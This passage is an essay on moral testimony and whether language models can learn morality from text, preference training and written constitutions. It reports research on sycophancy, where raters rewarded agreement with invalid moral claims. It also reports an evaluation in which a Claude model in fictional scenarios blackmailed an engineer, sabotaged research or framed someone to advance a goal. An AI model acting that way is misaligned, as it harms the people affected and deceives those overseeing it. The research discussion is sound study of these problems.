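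Matheson finds that the two main theories of testimony disagree about whether the hearer must identify the speaker in some respect, such as her behaviour or the groups she belongs to. Reductionists require this and non-reductionists don't. But on both theories, he argues, a speaker who knows that others contradict her should reveal something about herself. If he is right, the writer of the comment about landlords owes her readers more information about herself than someone who posts a shop's closing time. Somebody usually disputes the moral claims that adults bother to argue for, so an anonymous corpus lacks information about its authors for the claims where readers need it most.

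### Counting the verdicts

If you can't tell which writers to trust, you could side with the majority. The case for doing so rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge has the same chance of getting it right, independently of the others. As you add judges, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if each judge's chance is above 50%, and zero if it is below 50%.

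With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.6³, or 21.6%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which makes 64.8%. The effect is much larger with more judges:

| Number of judges | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
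| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Whether learning from millions of people makes moral conclusions more reliable depends on whether the typical writer is right more often than chance. On moral questions, that is hard to establish without relying on your own moral judgement, as McGrath's argument about experts showed. For centuries, most writing about slavery took it for granted, and counting more of those texts would only have made the wrong answer seem more reliable.

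The theorem also assumes that the judges decide independently, which isn't true if they copy one another. Suppose 60 of the 101 judges repeat what one famous preacher says. They always outvote the rest, so the majority is right only when the preacher is, which is 60% of the time. If only 21 repeat him and the other 80 decide independently, the majority is still right only about 71% of the time, instead of 98%.

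People's judgments can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on half of all questions. On the other half, everyone has grown up with the same prejudice, and each judge is right only 45% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of 101 judges will get nearly all of the first half right but only 16% of the second. That comes to about 58% overall, slightly worse than asking one judge at random.

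Developers often remove exact duplicates from a training corpus, but paraphrases of the same sermon in two hundred newsletters will remain, as will the extra copies that come from AI-written text. People who post every day also count for far more than people who never post. Reynolds makes the general point that agreement between sufficiently independent witnesses confirms more than agreement they owe to a common source. To weigh agreement among the moral claims in a corpus well, a model would need information about which claims were independent, and anonymous text often doesn't show where its author got the idea.

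### When the sources disagree

Sliwa thought Eleanor shouldn't rely on one friend's word to decide whether eating meat is wrong, because thoughtful people disagree about it. If that is right, no single essay in a corpus could settle the question either. But a corpus has the advantage of containing both sides, whereas someone who asks only one friend may never find out that the question is controversial. A model that has learned to predict an even split about meat and near-unanimity about torturing babies can at least distinguish a controversial question from an uncontroversial one.

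However, some disagreements in the text are not the kind of controversy Sliwa had in mind. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, notes that even the philosophers who take disagreement most seriously think it should lower your confidence only if you have good reason to think the other side reliable. A thousand trolls who defend cruelty for fun don't make cruelty controversial in that sense, although their posts do change the best prediction of what people will write.

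Disagreement can also be useful to people who don't defer to others. In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, Nguyen (2010) distinguishes two ways of using someone else's moral claim. You can adopt it directly, as a soldier obeys an order, or you can treat it as evidence of how well your own judgement is working. A student who has to do her own homework may not copy a classmate's answer, but she may compare answers and recheck her work if they differ. Nguyen thinks people who care about autonomy can't object to the second use, because "my judgement may be faulty here" isn't itself a moral claim.

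Fritz reaches a similar view by distinguishing three reactions to someone who disagrees with you. You might become less confident, suspend judgement, or switch to their belief. He argues that the plausible forms of pessimism count only against switching, since only then do you hold a moral belief on someone else's authority.

When several people disagree with you, it is harder to justify doubting your view without switching to theirs. Suppose you think reading your partner's messages is fine, and three friends each tell you it is wrong. If all four of you are right 60% of the time, independently, and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds that your friends are right are 1.5² to 1, a probability of about 69%. Similarly, if Nguyen's student finds that three classmates all got the same answer and it differs from hers, she has reason to think that theirs is correct, not just to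 check her own. If you refused to believe your friends until you saw why they were right, you would be withholding belief from a conclusion that your own evidence supported.

A model in pretraining can't use Nguyen's check, because it has no answer of its own to compare with other people's. After training, a developer could ask it to reason through a case and then to predict what most people would say, but both results would come from the same model. Reynolds proposes measuring how often a checker makes the same error when the system it is checking is wrong. If the overlap is large, agreement between the two adds little evidence that the answer is right.

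### Whose outlook a model expresses

If finished models simply reflected the disagreements in their training text, they should give divided answers to questions that divide people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It compared many users' verdicts on each dilemma with the same number of verdicts from each of ten models. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

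The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models agreed with the overall human preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed.

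A single forum user would give nearly the same verdict if you asked her a hundred times. Models that did so were behaving more like one user than like a crowd, which is some evidence that they have a settled outlook. Russo and colleagues treat this narrowness as a shortcoming, and it may be one for a tool that many people consult.

Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used to compare cultures in over a hundred countries. The models were often more secular, and more concerned with civil rights and the environment, than the average respondent in any of those countries. They included DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France as well as American models. Their answers were generally tolerant, except for those of Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931, which were more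 conservative and less secular. Even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, whose values none of the models reflected.

Talkie's result suggests that the choice of text matters, but Talkie is only one model, and other differences in how its developers built it could also explain the result. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* links training on mostly English text to a tilt towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Hand-picked data can have the same problem. Educated crowd workers in the United States supplied most of the 1.75 million moral judgements used to train Delphi, a model built to judge everyday actions. When several models agree on a moral question, it may be because they share a source, as the people who followed the preacher did.

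An outlook that belonged to the model should also survive some pressure. A novelist can write a convincing racist without being one, because she has her own views to return to when she stops writing. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for something comparable. They gave eight models, ten times each, a questionnaire with 119 possible positions on human nature, morality and society. When not told to play a role, the models all agreed on about half the positions, and each answered consistently enough to be told apart from the others. For example, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B favoured putting the group before the individual.

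The researchers then added one sentence that gave the model a role. Telling it "You are a philosopher" changed few answers, and "You are a tax accountant" changed more. Telling it that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most, especially on moral and social questions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined this role. General beliefs about whether the world is good or safe hardly changed under any role.

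In these results, the models resemble a novelist who stays partly in character during an interview. They returned to a default, but one sentence could shift some of their moral positions, and a position that depends on whether the user mentions tax is hard to call the model's own. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model has a belief if treating it as having one helps to explain and predict what it does, which lets them set aside whether models really believe anything. In that sense, a model can have a moral outlook even though nobody persuaded it of one.

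A model's defaults don't come from pretraining alone. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained version rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, and the post-trained version rated it lower on all three. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through training. She found that speaking in the first person as an AI became the default only in fine-tuning, when developers trained the OLMo models on a small, curated set of example dialogues. She studied models' statements about their own minds, which she thinks are evidence only if the words refer to the model and the state they describe helps to cause them. By that standard, "I think lying is wrong" from a model that has only been pretrained isn't a report of its views, since the "I" could be anyone in the corpus.

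## Whether human feedback in training is a kind of moral testimony

After pretraining, developers often have people compare pairs of a model's answers, then train the model to give answers more like the ones those people prefer. If those people are in effect telling the model what is right, the dispute about moral testimony applies directly to the model.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

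Suppose Nadia asks a model whether she can stay in bed on Friday, although she has promised to drive Leo to hospital. In answer A, the model tells her that Leo is relying on her, so she should go or find him another lift. In answer B, it tells her that she deserves a rest and that Leo will manage. Developers could use these answers in three steps:

1. *They ask raters to compare the answers.* Of 100 raters, 80 prefer A and 20 prefer B.
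2. *They fit a reward model.* This is a second model that gives each answer a score, r. Developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. *They adjust the first model to earn higher scores.* The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, since a model trained on scores alone may find odd answers that score well without being any good.

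The usual formula for fitting the reward model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). It gives 50% if the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises relative to B's. To predict that 80% of raters prefer A, the reward model has to score A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the choices as well as scores of −8.61 and −10, so A can score higher than B even if both answers are bad advice.

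The effect on the first model depends on the weight of the drift penalty, β. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the starting model gives A 30% of the time and B 70%. If β is 1, the odds of A rise by a factor of 4, and the trained model gives A 63% of the time. If β is 0.5, the factor is 16, and the model gives A 87% of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about a million, and the model almost never gives B, although a fifth of the raters preferred it. This may be one reason Russo and colleagues found that finished models gave nearly the same verdict every time on dilemmas that divide people.

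### Telling, rewarding and habituating

Eleanor's friend told her something that could be true or false. A rater who picks answer A also makes a claim that could be true or false if she was asked which answer gives morally better advice, just as someone can answer a question by nodding. But developers often ask something else. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three collections of human comparisons. In one, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In another, from the open website Chatbot Arena, users simply voted between two models' responses. Someone who votes for answer B may only mean that she would rather hear it.

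Even if a rater makes a moral claim, she makes it to the company that collects the ratings, which can believe her or not. Training on her rating only changes the model's parameters to make answers like A more likely.

Nobody vouches for most of the scores, either. A rater may have to justify a careless choice to her employer, but in step 3 the reward model scores thousands of new answers that no rater has read. Each score is an estimate of how people would have voted. If the estimate is wrong and Nadia gets terrible advice, no particular person told the model that the advice was good.

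The raters' choices also come without reasons. Perhaps they preferred A because Leo was relying on Nadia, but a reward model could fit their choices by favouring any answer that tells people to do something unpleasant. If Leo phones the following week to say that his sister will drive him, and raters then prefer an answer that lets Nadia stay in bed, a model that favours unpleasant instructions no longer fits their choices. A single comparison therefore conveys less than "eating meat is wrong", which at least identifies the act and the verdict, but many well-chosen comparisons could narrow down what the raters care about.

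Finally, Eleanor can doubt her friend or ask why she thinks so, but a model can't inspect an update and decline it. The drift penalty makes the model harder to change, but developers set its strength, and it limits the effect of good feedback as much as bad.

Preference training works differently from reward and punishment, though it might seem closer to them than to testimony. A parking fine changes what drivers do without persuading them of anything. A driver can still think the rule unjust and obey it only to avoid another fine, weighing the penalty against her other aims. In preference training, the algorithm changes the model directly, whether or not the model wants a high score, or wants anything.

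Aristotle's account of *habituation*, or moral learning through practice under correction, fits better. He thought people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and that a student of ethics needs good habits before he can benefit from explanations. A child shares her toys because her parents insist, comes to enjoy sharing, and only later understands why it is fair. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) compares habituation to machine learning because both involve improvement through experience. It also considers where a moral reward function could come from. One suggestion is to learn from watching moral exemplars.

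The child has advantages that a model lacks. When she grabs a toy back, she sees her brother cry, and she knows what it is like to lose a toy. A model that learns to give answer A practises giving advice about promises rather than keeping them. Aristotle also expected the child to eventually understand, whereas preference training can stop once the answers are good enough.

If this is right, pessimists shouldn't say that the model defers to its raters, since it doesn't take anyone's word, but they can still say that giving approved answers doesn't amount to understanding. Optimists can't defend preference training just by defending testimony. Sliwa's example of the trainee who learns to read X-rays helps them more, because preference training also consists of many verdicts on particular cases.

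### Raters who reward what pleases them

Aristotle wrote that people become both good and bad lyre players by playing the lyre, so learners need a good teacher. Raters might be bad teachers because they like being told they are right. A model trained on their choices could learn *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters favour agreement. They had a language model grade how far each response validated the user's claims, then compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The third collection, Community Alignment, was built to study differences in values and used annotators recruited in five countries.

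| Collection | Gap for all comparisons | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two responses most often tied. Raters also favoured agreement with valid factual claims, which isn't flattery. The 23.4-point figure is worrying because it suggests that Chatbot Arena users often preferred an answer that went along with a bad moral claim. However, a language model judged which moral claims were invalid, and that is itself a moral judgement. The model's overall verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

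Raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. On a test of advice about personal and moral problems, one model, SmolLM3, scored 41% for sycophancy after pretraining, 77% after imitating examples and 74% after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models are fairly small, and one of the tests counts any agreement with a user's opinion as sycophantic, even if the opinion is reasonable.

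Optimists can treat flattery as a fault in who was asked and how, which is how Sliwa treats Eleanor's choice of adviser. The differences between the collections support this view, and so does the fact that raters also favour answers that agree with some dubious factual claims. Pessimists can reply that McGrath's problem of checking moral experts applies to raters too. If raters reward answer B because they too want permission to stay in bed, the developer can discover the mistake only by making a moral judgement.

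### Corrections in words

A rater could instead write that answer B is wrong because Leo turned down another lift. That is ordinary impure testimony, in which a speaker makes a claim and gives a reason for it. If a user writes the same thing during a conversation, the model can consider it and can also disagree, so the exchange at least resembles weighing what someone says. But the correction doesn't by itself change how the model answers the next person.

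A correction has a lasting effect on the model only if developers turn it into training data, and the reason for the correction may be left out. If someone rewrites answer B and the developers train the model on the new version, the model learns to give better answers to Nadia, but the training data may not include the sentence about Leo's lift. If it does, the model learns to produce the reason too.

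Another approach keeps reasons separate from rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that builds up a set of moral reasons from a judge's feedback. Its designers eventually want the judge to be a human rather than a program that follows fixed rules. In their experiments, the agent learned from the judge only which duties it had. It learned which movements would fulfil a duty from a reward function that the designers wrote, and the judge's feedback did not correct that function.

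### Constitutions and their reasons

In 2022, Anthropic introduced a training method called *constitutional AI*. A model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a short written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and these comparisons replaced human ratings of harmfulness. *Self-CTRL* (2026) groups the method with others that train on a language model's judgements instead of human labels. The principles guided the criticism and the comparisons, but the training reinforced the rewritten or preferred answers.

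According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, Anthropic has since moved from a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to teaching its Claude models why they should act in certain ways. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic gives its reasons because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree". It compares Claude to an experienced professional who can be trusted to use judgement instead of a checklist, though it also lists some things Claude should never do. Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude and uses words such as "virtue" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts. When announcing the constitution, Anthropic also claimed that explaining its intentions makes good values more likely to develop in training.

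OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, but gives different grounds for it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the document is mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, who need something definite to criticise. The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's goals and the reasons for them, which help to resolve unclear cases. OpenAI wants its models to follow a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It doesn't want them to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on their own. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to its view of the good of society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

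Anthropic's constitution is much closer to moral testimony than a rater's choice is, because a named speaker, Anthropic, addresses the learner, makes moral claims and gives reasons for them. OpenAI's Model Spec is more like a law published with reasons that help officials and citizens interpret it. In Hills's terms, a model could follow OpenAI's chain of command without understanding why each instruction is right, whereas Anthropic says it wants its model to understand.

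Neither document can easily give a model the freedom to refuse. Suppose a teacher explains her views on promises, then drills her pupils until they say they agree. Even if her reasons were good, the pupils' agreement would be poor evidence of that. Similarly, if Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution and Claude endorses it, the training may explain the endorsement whether or not the constitution's reasons are sound.

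Written values can also reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had an automated judge reward a small model for showing them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down.

### Training on reasons and training on verdicts

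Anthropic tested part of its claim about reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it had a goal and could advance it by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%.

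Next, they generated new examples with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, since they got similar results when they repeated some of the tests with sets of the same size.

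The researchers got a further improvement from examples in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice did as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant itself faced temptation, with a rate of about 1%. When the researchers skipped the final step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

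This is the best evidence that explained reasons can teach a model more than correct behaviour alone. The model also carried what it learned from giving advice over to its own actions, as you'd hope someone who understands would. But the better examples differed in more than their reasons, since the added instruction named particular values and the rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways. Anthropic also tested its own models, and the tests measured behaviour rather than understanding.

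Another experiment found little benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a smaller model the same five rules in three ways: with no reason, as rules that its constitution assigned to it, or as rules that served a deeper value. The three versions did about equally well on tests of honesty and misbehaviour, and later training that rewarded rule-breaking overcame all of them to a similar degree. However, the deeper value was America's interests. The model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is like telling Owen not to mimic Martin's stammer because it would make the firm look bad. That reason isn't what makes mimicking him wrong, so a philosopher wouldn't expect it to convey much moral understanding. Khursheed, Morris and Roger also trained only one model on each version of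 the rules.

Other experiments bear on the question less directly:

- An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, rewarded a small model for reaching the verdict of a given moral theory and for reasoning as the theory does. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, its score for agreeing with utilitarianism rose by 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score for duty-based ethics by 0.450. These figures combine the effects of both rewards, so they don't show what the reasoning added.
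- De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small model only for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels. Afterwards, it changed its verdict less often when they swapped the order of the options (6.6% of the time instead of 14.3%). But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it identified the morals of fables slightly less accurately.

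The second result fits the suspicion that training on reasons mainly teaches models a way of talking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term *moral ventriloquism* for picking up the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. It found that models' explanations were almost equally sophisticated across six very different dilemmas, where people's reasoning would vary more.

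Models can also learn to state a principle without reliably acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional charter for choosing the crews of trading ships, then on example decisions. In one test, the examples always followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five perfectly. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. They helped less when they described these two rules without showing anyone apply them. In another test, every example fitted both the charter and the aim of making money, and the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two later conflicted. When 2% of the examples favoured money over the charter, compliance in those conflicts fell to 13%, but the model still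 endorsed the charter in conversation.

Hills and Sliwa would both expect reasons to help, whether as material for practice or as knowledge in themselves, so Anthropic's result doesn't decide between them. Another result from Kutasov and colleagues should interest pessimists. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". The researchers take this to mean that the models hadn't fully identified with Claude. The models may have learned a set of values as someone else's, though the two questions might just call up different parts of the training text.

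## The argument that people also learn morality from others' words

Long before Eleanor asked her friend about meat, adults had told her not to hit, to share her toys and to say sorry. If learning ethics from other people's words rules out understanding it, that seems to be as much a problem for her as for a language model. This thought is the basis of the *parity argument*:

1. People get their moral concepts, and most of their first moral beliefs, from what others tell them.
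2. People who learned morality this way can come to understand why moral claims are true.
3. No difference between these people and a system trained on text matters to whether it can understand them too.
4. So the fact that a system learned morality from words doesn't by itself rule out its understanding morality.

Hardly anyone would deny the second premise, since that would mean that almost nobody understands why cruelty is wrong. The conclusion is also modest. Two pupils can read the same chapter about promises, and one may understand it while the other only memorizes it, so you can't tell which one understands it just from knowing that both read it. The parity argument is a reply to the claim that a model can't understand morality because it has only read about it. Showing that a model does understand morality still requires evidence about that model.

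### What children accept on an adult's word

Many psychologists would dispute the first premise. *Trust and Skepticism* (Li, 2022), a dissertation on how children use moral testimony, describes two research traditions that give other people's words a small role. One, associated with Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana, holds that preschoolers already distinguish moral rules from conventions. In a typical study, a researcher asks whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children tend to say that the teacher can change the rule about where to hang coats but can't make it all right to hit someone. On this theory, children learn that hitting is wrong largely by seeing what it does to people, whether as victim, culprit or bystander. The other tradition holds that some moral responses are innate. In one of its best-known experiments, infants aged 6 to 10 months were more likely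 to reach for a character that had helped another character than for one that had hindered it.

Children can also resist pressure from their peers. Kim, Chen, Smetana and Greenberger tested whether American preschoolers would go along with other children who raised their hands to say that hitting was good. Only 20% went along on even one of the four trials.

But preschoolers already know what hitting is, so Li tested how they judge unfamiliar acts. She told stories about made-up acts to 379 children aged 3 to 5 and 180 adults in the United States and China. In one, Devon "mibs" Casey, who gets upset and starts crying. Participants then watched a video of a woman who had heard the same story. She either gave no verdict, said that mibbing was good because she got to decide, or said that it was good because Devon could play with the new toy afterwards. Finally, participants said whether the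 act was good or bad.

| What the woman said | Children's answers that the act was bad | Adults' answers that the act was bad |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| Good, because she gets to decide | 57.4% | 94.4% |
| Good, because Devon can play with the toy | 48.2% | 98.9% |

The first row counts against the first premise. Nobody had told these children that mibbing was bad, but most concluded this because it made someone cry. They had all had years of moral instruction, though, so the result doesn't show what they would have thought without any. The other two rows show how much a stranger's word can change children's judgements. However, "mibbing" was a new word, so some children may have changed their minds about what Devon did rather than about whether it is all right to make someone cry.

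Words matter more when children can't see the harm for themselves. In a study by Rottman and colleagues that Li describes, 7-year-olds heard about aliens who painted their faces white. This looks harmless, but children could come to see it as wrong after hearing that it hurt others. Hussar and Harris studied children who, unlike Eleanor, became vegetarians early in life. Their families ate meat, but what they heard about animal welfare from someone outside the family persuaded them. Most of them had probably never seen the inside of a slaughterhouse.

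The first premise is therefore too strong. People learn a great deal of morality from words, but they add it to what they already know from crying and from seeing others cry. A better objection for critics of the parity argument is to admit that words help people understand morality but deny that words *alone* are enough, since no child has ever had to learn from words alone. The argument now depends on the third premise, and on whether children's other sources of learning are necessary for understanding or just make it easier.

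### Being hurt and reading about it

Sliwa argues that first-hand experience can give people moral understanding, using George Orwell's account of an execution he watched in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell wrote that until then he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Orwell saw that the execution was wrong, rather than reasoning his way to that conclusion.

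Sliwa thinks experience helps because it reveals more of what makes an act wrong. If someone tells you that prisons are dehumanising, you may come to know that they are, but if you visit one, you see the many large and small ways in which they are. Part of what makes an act wrong is what it is like for the victim, and she finds it plausible that nobody can fully appreciate the shame of a survivor of sexual assault without having been through something similar. She also borrows the philosopher David Lewis's point that once you have tasted Vegemite, you can remember the taste, imagine it and recognise it. Similarly, someone who has been poor can imagine what poverty is like for others and is quicker to notice its signs.

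Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that victims understand something about a wrong that nobody else can understand in the same way. One of his examples is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom a senior scientist repeatedly groped and once forcibly kissed. She developed chronic pain and left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she was too ashamed to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, so she didn't get the benefits. Vanello thinks part of what makes sexual harassment wrong is the pain of having to rethink your life as that of someone who has been harassed. Only people who have been through this know what it is like. If he is right, neither a model nor a person who has never been harassed can fully understand why harassment is wrong.

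Wood's case also gives some support to the parity argument. At the time, there was no term for what had happened to her. On the account Vanello adopts, concepts such as *sexual harassment* have to come from people who compare their own experiences and work out what they have in common. Others can then learn the concept, use it to explain why harassment is wrong, and recognise new cases, even if nobody has ever harassed them.

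People can also learn from others something of what an experience is like. Vanello cites Yuri Cath, who thinks that such knowledge comes in degrees, so a good listener can get some of it but never as much as the person who had the experience. Vanello also discusses Lidal Dror's example of Jane, a white woman who is an expert on the American civil rights movement and knows all the facts about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Dror accepts that Jane can't know how it feels to be a Black woman facing discrimination, but thinks she can still understand how racism works. He thinks that oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, such as unequally or with less freedom, and that Jane can know about this without having suffered it. Orwell's essay also shows what testimony can do, since most of its readers have never seen an execution but can still understand why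 the puddle matters.

But Orwell's readers have walked round puddles, and Jane has presumably been treated unfairly at some point, if not because of her race. They understand other people's experiences partly by extending their own. A model trained only on text has no pain or humiliation of its own to extend, unless training produced it. The replies from Cath and Dror show that people can understand a kind of wrong without having suffered it, but not that someone who had never suffered anything could understand every kind.

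How much this matters depends on the kind of wrong. Text can describe quite fully how Nadia let Leo down. It is harder to explain why Owen was cruel to mimic Martin's stammer without relying on the listener's memory of being laughed at. A model could learn that people find mockery humiliating, and even which kinds they mind most, without knowing what humiliation is like. On Hills's account, it might still understand why Owen was wrong, as long as it could explain this and judge similar cases correctly. On Sliwa's account, it would know less than Martin does about why Owen was wrong, and whether it knew enough would depend on the context.

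Some moral knowledge may never have been written down. Sliwa points out that before people began to speak of "stalking" in the early 1990s, a victim could know very well how someone was wronging her and still be unable to explain it to others. A child who lived with the victim might notice that she was afraid to answer the door, but a model can learn only from what somebody managed to write down.

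### Feeling, acting and choosing a teacher

Someone might object that a model can't understand morality because it has no emotions. Sliwa's account offers a possible reply, since it treats emotion as only one source of moral knowledge. She thinks a person with impaired emotional responses may compensate by getting better at moral reasoning. However, having weak emotions isn't the same as having none, and a text-trained model also lacks perception, so its reasoning would have to compensate for both.

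Vanello says that when you get angry about a remark, you are judging that it was offensive, and you will usually calm down if you find out that it wasn't. A system might learn which remarks are offensive by studying when people get angry and what makes them stop. But your anger also makes you notice the remark in the first place, so a model without emotions would need some other way of noticing offensive remarks that nobody had asked it about.

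Children also act and experience the consequences. This matters for habituation, but it is less clear that understanding requires it. The children in Li's study had never mibbed anyone and knew about the consequences only from a story and some drawings. You can also practise Hills's six abilities by explaining and judging cases, without having broken a promise yourself.

Acting gives people a way to find out that they were wrong. If Owen is too blunt about Martin's presentation, he will see it in Martin's face. A model in training learns only that a rater preferred a different answer, and the rater may never have met anyone like Martin. This indirect feedback could make a model learn more slowly or learn the wrong lessons, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't understand the right ones.

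The last difference is that people can choose whom to trust. Sliwa considers a woman who is bad at judging moral questions herself but usually does the right thing because she has reliable advisers. Sliwa argues that the woman still has some moral understanding, because if she couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones, she would get good advice only by luck and wouldn't gain knowledge from it. Moral advisers don't have qualifications as doctors and lawyers do, so people need some moral judgement to spot the kindness, integrity and good sense that make a good one.

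Young children don't choose their parents, just as a model doesn't choose its training text, but they soon become selective about whom they trust. According to Li, studies have found that preschoolers use people's good or bad behaviour to decide whose word to rely on, and that children prefer to take moral advice from helpful people, though no one had directly studied how or why children come to regard someone as a moral expert. If children can learn to be selective after starting with teachers they didn't choose, then a model's lack of choice over its sources isn't decisive. It would matter more if the model never learned to distinguish good moral advice from bad, because its correct verdicts would then depend on its developers having picked the right text, much as the woman would have been lucky in her advisers.

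### What it would take to outgrow reliance

Pessimists can reply that children are a special case. In the passage that Sliwa quotes, Hills asks people to think for themselves only if they are mature adults who are able to. This *maturity condition* makes reliance on others a stage that people should outgrow. Li complains that philosophers haven't made clear why children's dependence is more acceptable than adults'. The most natural answer is that small children can't yet think moral questions through. If so, ability matters rather than age, and we can at least ask whether a model has it.

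A child might begin by relying on others, just as Eleanor could believe her friend first and work out the reasons later. Li gives the example of a girl who keeps the fun toy and gives her sister the boring one. Her parents tell her this is unfair, and she believes them without really seeing why. After enough cases like this, she can tell for herself when something is unfair. Hills similarly allows that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards virtue.

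Li's results suggest that children outgrow some kinds of reliance before others. She also had the children rate the made-up acts from 0 (very good) to 3 (very bad). American five-year-olds gave an average rating of 2.38 when the woman offered no verdict and 2.02 when she said that she got to decide, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For Chinese five-year-olds, the ratings were 2.49 and 2.28, a much smaller drop than among four-year-olds. But when the woman said that Devon could play with the toy, the ratings fell to 1.78 in the United States and 1.75 in China. Five-year-olds seem to be learning to ignore "because I say so", but they are still taken in by a bad reason, while almost no adults were. Li compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up, so this order is only suggestive.

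In a second study, Li introduced 261 children aged 4 to 6 and 163 adults to two speakers, one who thought for herself and one who relied on what someone had told her. Some participants heard the speakers judge acts such as pushing, and others heard them say what was inside a container. When asked who had the better reason, adults chose the speaker who relied on testimony at a rate below chance for moral questions, but not for questions about containers. Children didn't make this distinction. American children treated both speakers' reasons as equally good, and Chinese children tended to prefer independent thinking for both kinds of question. The unease that philosophers feel about Eleanor may therefore develop as people grow up, perhaps because they come to see the value of moral understanding, or because their culture teaches them to admire people who make up their own minds.

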